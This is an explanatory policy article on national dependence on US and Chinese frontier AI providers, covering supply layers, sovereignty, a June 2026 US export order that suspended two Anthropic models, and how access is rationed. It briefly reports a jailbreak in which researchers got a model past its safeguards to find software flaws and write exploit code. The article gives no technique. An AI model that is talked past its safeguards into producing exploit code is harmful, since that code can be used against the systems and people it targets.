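# Dependence on Foreign Providers of Frontier AI and Access to Advanced Models

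## What it means to depend on foreign frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Businesses use them to write software, security teams use them to look for flaws in code, and officials use them to translate and draft text. Nearly all come from two countries, the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China (companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba). *Sovereign by necessity*, by University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), calls these two the producer states and all others, to varying degrees, the dependent states.

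Reliance on a foreign supplier becomes strategic dependence when the product matters and the buyer cannot replace it quickly or cheaply. Many imports don't carry this risk. A country that buys all its office chairs abroad can find another seller within weeks and keep using its old chairs until then. In a state that depends on foreign frontier AI, ministries, banks and hospitals rely on models that foreign firms build and host and that a foreign government can regulate. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for customers everywhere.

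### The layers of supply

Suppose a lawyer in Lisbon types a question into a legal research tool. The tool is an application, which one company builds on top of another company's model. It sends the question to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software use the model while it stays on its provider's servers. The model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. These are held on specialised chips in a data centre, often one whose machines a cloud company rents out. Singh and Sengupta (2025) note in *Sovereign AI* that US firms design most of the advanced chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Supply can be stopped at each of these layers, and the effects differ considerably from one layer to another.

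| Layer | Who can stop supply | What happens to a user abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government, through export licences; the states that host chip factories and the makers of chipmaking machines | Installed chips keep working, but expansion and replacement stall |
| Data centres | The owner, the host state, the power supplier | Capacity at that site disappears |
| Cloud | The cloud company, or a government with jurisdiction over it | Rented machines, and the data on them, go out of reach |
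| Weights | The developer, by not releasing them; its government, by forbidding export | Copies already downloaded still run; newer versions never arrive |
| API | The model provider, or its government | Service ends at once |
| Applications | The vendor, or any supplier the vendor relies on | The product fails or switches to another model |

If a government bans further sales of chips or model weights, buyers keep the chips and downloaded weights they already have, and the damage builds over months or years as demand grows and hardware ages. API access leaves customers with no such reserve, so they lose use of the model as soon as access ends.

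US export controls have moved from the slow layers to the fast one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tighter limits on advanced chips bound for China from October 2022, then a January 2025 rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order was the first to apply to a running model. Intermediaries offered little protection. Customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

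The states that produce frontier AI also depend on foreign suppliers. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which itself relies on Taiwanese factories.

### Renting a model and holding one

Customers with API access send text to the provider's machines and get text back, but they never possess the model. Even a version that a customer has paid to adapt usually stays on the provider's servers. The provider can raise the price, change the model's behaviour, refuse certain requests or close the account.

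Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A ministry that has the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model without anyone's permission, and a foreign order can't delete its copy. But the hardware requirements can be large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. That would fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips, at 140 gigabytes per chip, and leave no space for the other data needed to run the model. A state that holds the weights but rents the chips from a foreign cloud still depends on a foreign provider, though for computing power rather than for the model itself.

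Training a model and running it, which is called inference, have very different hardware requirements. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* describes A.X K1, a South Korean model from SK Telecom with 519 billion parameters. Its developers trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips. At one byte per parameter, the finished model fits on a single server with eight of those chips, though serving a whole country would take many such servers. A.X K1 was also a modest project by the standards of the leading developers. Woodward and Rogoyski use a cluster of 100,000 chips as their working unit of frontier computing in 2026.

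A country that cannot train a frontier model may still be able to run a good one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some industry analysts believe most of the economic value and nearly all the legal exposure lie in running models, while most of the money that governments announce goes toward training them. Running a model also takes ongoing work. Singh and Sengupta, of the consultancy Accenture, point out that updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services can introduce foreign dependencies into a system that started without them.

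### How much dependence

Three quantities define how dependent a user is: the share of its AI use that comes from abroad, the time it needs to switch, and the value it loses in the meantime. If supply stops completely, the loss before switching is roughly

share × monthly value × months to switch.

A hypothetical hospital group gains $1 million a month from AI systems that transcribe and file medical notes. A single foreign model does 80% of that work, and switching to another takes three months. A sudden cut-off would cost the group 0.8 × $1 million × 3, or $2.4 million. If the replacement does the job only 90% as well, the group would keep losing $80,000 a month after the switch. Because the foreign share is multiplied by the switching time, even a group that relied entirely on foreign models would lose little during a switch that took an afternoon.

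The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye named the two kinds of loss in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is the loss an outside change causes before a country alters its policies, and vulnerability is the loss that remains after it has adjusted. In their example, two countries that each import 35% of their petroleum are equally sensitive to a price rise, but if one can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. In the hospital's case, the $2.4 million measures sensitivity and the $80,000 a month measures vulnerability.

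Sensitivity and vulnerability also have different remedies. A second model, tested in advance, reduces sensitivity by making the switch faster. It reduces vulnerability only if it is nearly as good as the model it replaces, and how good it must be varies by task. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that much defensive security work, such as sorting through logs or reviewing code, does not require a frontier model. But a team needs one when it is trying to find an unknown flaw before an attacker who has a better model.

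Economists had connected such losses to political power well before Keohane and Nye. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman studied how Germany in the 1930s made the small economies of south-eastern Europe dependent on trade with it. He argued that the power came from being able to interrupt the trade. This power grew with how much the weaker partner gained from the trade and how slow and painful it would be to find other partners. It also rested on asymmetry, since the same shipments could be most of Bulgaria's exports and a small share of Germany's imports.

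Frontier AI has this kind of asymmetry, but American labs earn a growing part of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign customers hurts them too. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a restraint on extreme measures. However, the government gives the order while the labs lose the sales, and in June 2026 the prospect of those losses did not restrain the government.

### Hubs, chokepoints and model providers

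Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, extended this idea from pairs of trading partners to global networks. These networks usually grow unevenly because newcomers connect where most others already are, so a few nodes become hubs that nearly all traffic crosses. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub only if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that jurisdiction.

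A state with jurisdiction over a network's central hubs can watch the traffic, which "Weaponized Interdependence" calls the panopticon effect, or deny an adversary access, which it calls the chokepoint effect. The paper's main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks exchange payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under European sanctions and heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

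A model provider fits much of this description. A few firms in one jurisdiction control most users' access to the technology, and the US government has the legal authority and, since June 2026, has used it. Woodward and Rogoyski call the order a chokepoint closing. The panopticon effect also applies, perhaps more strongly than it did to SWIFT. A payment message holds names and an amount, while a prompt may hold a company's source code or a draft of a ministry's negotiating position. A US court can order the provider to hand over what it stores.

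The comparison with SWIFT is weaker in explaining why users stay. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so leaving on its own would achieve nothing. An AI model gives a law firm the same answers whether or not anyone else subscribes, so the firm can change supplier without persuading others to follow. Farrell and Newman's account of how hubs form depends on network effects like SWIFT's, whereas model providers owe their position mainly to the cost of training and the quality of their models. Shared tools and habits also discourage customers from switching, but less strongly than network effects do. Open weights can also be freely downloaded and shared, which is not possible with SWIFT.

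A producer state's leverage over its customers is therefore strong when it first cuts off access and weakens as they switch to other models. How much leverage remains depends on how much better frontier models are than the best model those customers can get elsewhere. Having China as a second producer state helps customers only to a degree, because China can also restrict what its firms release.

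### How concentrated supply is

Writers on this subject usually take their figures from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that launched a Sovereign AI Index in April 2026. They often cite its findings that about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, and that firms from those two countries built all fifty of the top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski report all fifty, citing the April edition, but the August 2026 update uses the weaker wording "virtually all".

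CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) takes both concentration figures from other sources. The index itself catalogues government-backed AI projects and excludes the United States and China. For the ranking of models, it cites LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The leaderboard is a reasonable guide to which models people like, but it doesn't reliably show which models a power company or an army would find hard to do without.

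The 90% figure originally comes from Epoch AI, which found that as of May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.) The estimate is a year and a half old and covers only the clusters Epoch knows about; Epoch says some new ones will be missing. It also counts clusters by location, which can understate American control. For example, Epoch lists a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi under the United Arab Emirates, although US companies are to help operate it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* says the United States and China "control" more than 90% of AI data-centre capacity, which is a similar figure for a slightly different measure.

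None of these objections changes the broad picture, since no plausible correction would turn 90% into 50%. But they do limit what the figure can show. It measures where supply comes from, which is at most the first of the three quantities above, and not how long a Portuguese bank would need to switch or what it would lose.

### Three meanings of sovereignty

Governments that want less of this dependence say they want "sovereign AI", and they mean at least three things by it.

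The most literal form of independence is self-sufficiency, which means making everything at home. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate entirely from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, finds near monopolies at every layer of the AI stack and concludes that states can only choose between forms of managed dependency.

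If the choice is one of degree, one can try to calculate the right degree, and Singh and Sengupta do. Their planner divides a budget among data, computing, models and local norms to raise a sovereignty score S, and separately picks a level of openness O between 0 (isolation) and 1 (full international integration). The planner maximises

W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO,

where α is the weight on sovereignty, g and k set the benefits of openness, p is the cost of exposure and λ is the country's aversion to risk. Setting the derivative with respect to O to zero gives O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, provided that this falls between 0 and 1. Openness rises with its benefits and falls with its risks, as one would hope. But S has dropped out of the answer. Given the same weights, a country with excellent domestic models should open itself exactly as far as a country with none. Keohane and Nye's distinction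 suggests otherwise, because a good substitute at home is precisely what makes exposure cheaper.

Control over use is a more modest aim. It means deciding where a model runs, what data it runs on, whose law governs it and how it behaves. According to CNAS, most countries think of sovereignty at the model layer in this way, as the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home without a foreign firm's API. Culture is also a motive. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, contrary to Seoul's position, and that this spurred Korean work on national models.

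Firms now sell this kind of control. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which the CNAS index lists with a budget of $3.54 billion, is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. It runs on Oracle's cloud and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and both companies are American. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, found that they increase domestic control but often change the form of dependence on these companies without ending it.

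Freedom from coercion means that no foreign government can extract concessions by threatening to stop supply. An analysis in Lawfare (2026), published four months before the Anthropic order, described many countries as already hedging against the chance that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. Abu Dhabi's cloud offers little protection against such threats. A country that imports models from several rivals, and could manage without any one of them, may be well protected even if it builds none itself.

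Satellite navigation is a precedent that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Although Europe was a treaty ally, it paid for its own system, Galileo. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together the three programmes cost tens of billions of dollars.

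## How the United States cut off two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using either model. By midnight the company had disabled both for all customers worldwide, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

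### Eighteen days

The order followed a report of a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account, describes this as routine defensive work that the filters normally blocked as a precaution. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic was testing its own products, but the letter it received contained no technical evidence to counter the results.

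The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were the last resort. Anthropic disputes this. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that the company complained of getting a 90-minute ultimatum, no technical details and no genuine request to cooperate. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

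Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Its main requirement was that, until further notice, Anthropic obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

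Under US export law, a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Boston without a green card, and apparently also an American in Paris because of his location. Anthropic could still have served citizens and permanent residents inside the United States, but it had no reliable way to identify them. An IP address gives a rough location and a payment card identifies a bank, but neither establishes citizenship or permanent residence. When a business sends requests through the API, the person typing may be an employee or customer unknown to Anthropic.

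Anthropic told customers that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that both models would become unavailable and that its other models would keep running. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks a total shutdown was probably the only way to comply. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that it may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown certainly gave American customers a reason to object. But a narrower service, limited to American organisations that could vouch for each of their users, would have been hard to set up in one evening.

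More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking for the restrictions to end, and on Monday 15 June Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Lutnick partly eased the restrictions on 26 June, two weeks after the government's first letter (one law firm's widely cited summary says one week). Fable 5 remained unavailable, but he dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

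On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Lutnick withdrew it for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July.

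Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

### How a letter can stop exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and a company that wants to sell an item abroad checks the list and applies for a licence if the destination requires it.

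With an is-informed letter, the bureau bypasses the list and privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026), reporting on the hearing in July, adds that the Anthropic letter went out without any interagency review.

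Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly before, mostly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds nothing novel in the tool itself, but applying it to every foreigner in the world was new.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

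Neither provision fits well. A risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian intelligence could justify requiring a licence for sales to those two countries, and perhaps to countries known for passing goods on, but Lutnick applied the requirement to Danes and Canadians as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The Act also sets out an interagency process, with public notice, for deciding what counts as an emerging technology. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard.

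### Whether using a model is an export

All this assumes that a foreigner who asks Fable 5 a question receives an export. The regulations define exporting as sending or taking an item out of the United States. They also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, because the person could take the knowledge home.

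Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might control: a model's weights, its dangerous answers, and all use of the running model. The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have affected the company's foreign employees and hardly any customers. Lutnick's order covered all use, which is the hardest of the three to fit into the regulations.

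Commerce had long taken the opposite view. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Companies widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the Anthropic letter went out. The bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that a "release" has to reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access alone does not. Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, design or source code.

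Commerce has two plausible replies. The first concerns distillation, the practice of sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. If a Chinese laboratory can extract much of a model's ability this way, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Anthropic has itself complained of such extraction. The Harvard essay answers that an engineer can, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations exempt finished programs from the deemed-export rule. If that doesn't turn a program into controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

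The other reply is that the model's answers might themselves be exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build such a tool might count. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But the argument would cover only the dangerous answers. A ban on every use of Fable 5, including translating a menu, would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was in dispute.

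In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology from abroad. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought the bureau lacked this authority. That inference is reasonable, but one chamber's vote on a pending bill can't settle what a 2018 statute means.

Commerce addressed remote access again in November 2026, this time with a public rule about chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they could not buy by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Because the licence applies to the hardware, the rule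 can work without the claim that remote use is itself an export, which was the weakest step in the argument against Anthropic.

Lawyers have disagreed. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. On access, however, the Harvard essay and Mayer Brown both find that the department went beyond anything it had claimed before. Their case is the stronger one because the older opinions support it.

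### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion makes software for litigators and employs developers who work from Canada. It was building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage cases. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model.

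In its complaint, excerpted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that Anthropic had acted only on the government's command and under threat of enforcement. It argued that Commerce's order exceeded the department's powers under the Act and that no existing export category covers a model in the cloud. Legion also invoked a rule from sanctions law that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from government bans. It wanted the court to strike down the order. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports that Legion also wanted its access back while the case ran, to save its business from destruction.

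Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Press coverage of Legion's suit dates from June, and the suit's current status is unclear. American courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to order. They make an exception when a defendant has stopped voluntarily and could easily start again, and Legion can argue that the exception applies because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. If the case was dismissed anyway, no judge will have decided whether using a model is an export, and Commerce can make the same claim in another letter.

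### What customers lost, and why they had no claim

Legion could go to court, but most customers had no practical remedy because Lutnick's letter was binding on Anthropic. The letter set out how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but included no procedure for a customer, such as a hospital in Lyon, to request an exemption. The same was true for customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic restored the model on its own services first and promised to restore it on those three clouds "as quickly as possible".

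Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy against Anthropic. Spencer Fane is more cautious. The firm explains that contracts for online services typically grant credits for short outages and allow customers to leave after very long ones, and the eighteen-day suspension fell between the two. Clauses that excuse a supplier from performing in a war or a natural disaster only sometimes include government action, and most barely cover a regulator withdrawing a single model. The firm now advises customers to negotiate for prompt notice of any order to withdraw a model, help with moving to another model, and a right to terminate that depends on how long the suspension lasts.

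The shutdown probably did less damage than the headlines suggested. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available from the same supplier through the same interface, and a company whose software could call either model might have switched within minutes. For many users, the switching time, measured in months in the hospital example, was close to zero. They lost only the difference in quality between the two models, for under three weeks.

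Some users had more trouble than others. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that owners of systems that automatically adopt a supplier's latest model may not have known they were using Fable 5. In regulated industries, switching models could mean repeating validation work and checking promises made to customers. Security teams had the best reason to want these particular models, and those in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Foreign members waited longer than the approved American ones, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to international partners.

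Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe, who had already had trouble getting Fable 5 to answer bland questions about drug patents, found it more restrictive after its return. Foreign users, such as a developer in Warsaw, now had a model whose behaviour reflected a bargain between Anthropic and the US government in which nobody had represented them.

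### Kill switch or hasty security measure

European politicians from otherwise opposed parties took the order as proof that Washington had a kill switch and could turn off another country's technology at will. Jordan Bardella and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, from opposite ends of French politics, both read it as a lesson in dependence. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* describes the suspension as the moment the kill switch became real. Küsters, in *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5*, sees the order as more of a geopolitical signal than a security necessity, partly because every leading model is vulnerable to jailbreaks to some extent. In Rostoum's view, the United States had shown that it can use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, acting alone and leaving others without meaningful recourse.

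The security case looks thin. Smaller models could do the same thing, and Commerce did not restrict them. Christakis rejects the kill-switch reading, but he points out that the order covered a French or British expert defending a power grid and not an American criminal, which is one of the best arguments for suspicion. He also cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and when pressed he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

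A weak security case is not enough to show that the government planned to cut off Europe. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, reviews the other powers the government could have used if it wanted the models offline for everyone. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and they exempt informational materials. The Defense Production Act is meant for directing production and is poorly suited to recalling a product. No agency can recall an AI model the way regulators can recall a drug. Export controls were available that evening, and they apply to foreigners by design. In the 1990s, Washington likewise restricted the export of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it at home.

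Reports of the government's first request support this reading. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to pull the models for all users, including Americans, and seem to have been content when it did. The exemption of 26 June is harder to reconcile with this reading. For four days approved American organisations had Mythos 5 back while European ones did not, so by then the government was using nationality to decide who regained access first. It may have done so only for convenience, since it could vet domestic infrastructure companies faster than foreign ones. But Christakis's observation that the measure affected Americans and foreigners alike is true of Mythos 5 only for the first two weeks.

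The strongest evidence that the cutoff was not a deliberate foreign-policy weapon is that the US government is not known to have demanded anything of a foreign government. A state that cuts off supply to coerce another has to tell it what to concede. The US government gave its demands and the terms of release to Anthropic.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. According to Steptoe, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The public record doesn't settle which it was, but it suggests that foreign users lost access as a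 side effect of a dispute between the US government and an American company.

This is only partly reassuring for a dependent state. A government can try to guard against deliberate coercion by staying on good terms with Washington, but good terms offered no protection in June, when the order treated British and Russian citizens alike. Foreign governments can also do little to foresee or prevent a dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department over jailbreaks.

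Whatever Lutnick intended on 12 June, a month later Kessler, the head of the bureau, was describing the power to restrict models as a standing threat. At the July hearing, a congressman questioned whether the government could make the next AI company cooperate with a testing scheme that is officially voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

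The effect on American companies restrained the use of this power in June. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so the order cut off American companies too, and some of them complained loudly. That restraint may not last. Greenberg Traurig has advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Once such checks work reliably, Commerce could send the same letter without cutting off American customers.

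## How access is rationed, and why it is not a right

When Fable 5 returned in July, foreign users regained access to a service that no one was obliged to provide. Anthropic sold it to them because it wanted their business and the US government allowed the sale. This arrangement usually works as well as any other subscription. The lack of a right to access matters when a company or government considers a model too dangerous for general sale and has to choose who may use it.

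Basic bank accounts show what a right to a service looks like. Under a directive that the European Union adopted in 2014, anyone legally resident in the EU can open one. A bank that turns an applicant down must normally explain why in writing and set out how to complain. Four features make this an entitlement:

1. a published rule on who qualifies and on what terms;
2. a defined class of holders, so that applicants can tell whether they belong to it;
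3. notice, with reasons, when someone refuses or withdraws access;
4. a remedy, meaning somebody independent who can reverse the decision.

The directive also requires banks to refuse an account that would break money-laundering law, and lets them keep their reasons secret when national security requires it. Access to a frontier model could likewise be a right with limits. So far, no arrangement for sharing access to these models meets all four tests.

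### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but decided against selling it to the public. It created Project Glasswing, a coalition that began with more than forty organisations, among them Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Members may use the model only for defence, Techzine reports. The first version, Mythos Preview, found thousands of software flaws. By June roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, had it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, and also chose its partners.

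Leaving the choice to the developer has sensible reasons behind it. Anthropic knew better than anyone what Mythos could do, and it could admit a company that maintains widely used software without waiting for a legislature. But if a Portuguese water company had asked to join, no published rule would have obliged Anthropic to admit it or even to answer. Members have whatever protection their contracts give them. European competition law can sometimes force a dominant firm to supply a customer, but courts have mostly limited this to inputs that a rival business cannot do without.

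Most early members were American. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* lists American agencies, companies and several banks, plus Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks use every day, findings that no European institution could see.

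Outsiders did benefit indirectly. If Microsoft repairs a flaw that Mythos found in Windows, the update reaches users in Lisbon as well as Chicago. But when an organization alone maintains its software, as a bank does with an in-house payment system, nobody else will search the code, so the organization needs the model itself.

### A published ranking of countries

In its final week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to ration AI by country. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. All other countries were in the middle tier.

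A middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with the US. Data-centre companies that passed US vetting could exceed those limits. Woodward and Rogoyski measure frontier computing in clusters of 100,000 chips, so the basic allowance was half a cluster over three years.

The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each managing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to do that many. Developers could send such weights to companies with headquarters in the top tier but generally needed a licence to send them to anyone else. A bank in Warsaw could still use the model through an API, because the rule did not control the model's outputs. The threshold was a rough guide to danger, since better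 training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

Allies in the middle tier had several objections. Only ten of the EU's 27 members made the top tier. Poland, which hosts American troops, and Portugal, a founding member of NATO, had the same status as countries with no US alliance at all. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which a company can normally move equipment from Germany to Poland without permission. And it steered investment toward top-tier countries, because even companies with the most generous form of approval could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. This gave cloud companies a regulatory reason to build in Germany rather than Poland.

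The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said, among other reasons, that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Washington has since negotiated with some governments one at a time. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted conditions for getting American chips.

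On the first two tests, this unpopular rule did better than anything Washington has tried since. Anyone could read it, and any government, including Poland's, could look up its tier and complain about it publicly. Under the Commerce Department's ordinary procedures, a company denied a licence would have received reasons and could have appealed within the department. But countries had no procedure for contesting their tiers, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review.

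### The American system since June 2026

The present system rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out who gets access to "covered frontier models" first. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Everyone else gets access later, and the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model first.

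Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of new models. Under Section 5(c), it creates no right or benefit enforceable against the United States. Most executive orders end with a clause like Section 5(c), but it matters more than usual here because no statute gives anyone access either. The order names some intended beneficiaries, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but all of them are American, and it does not mention allies.

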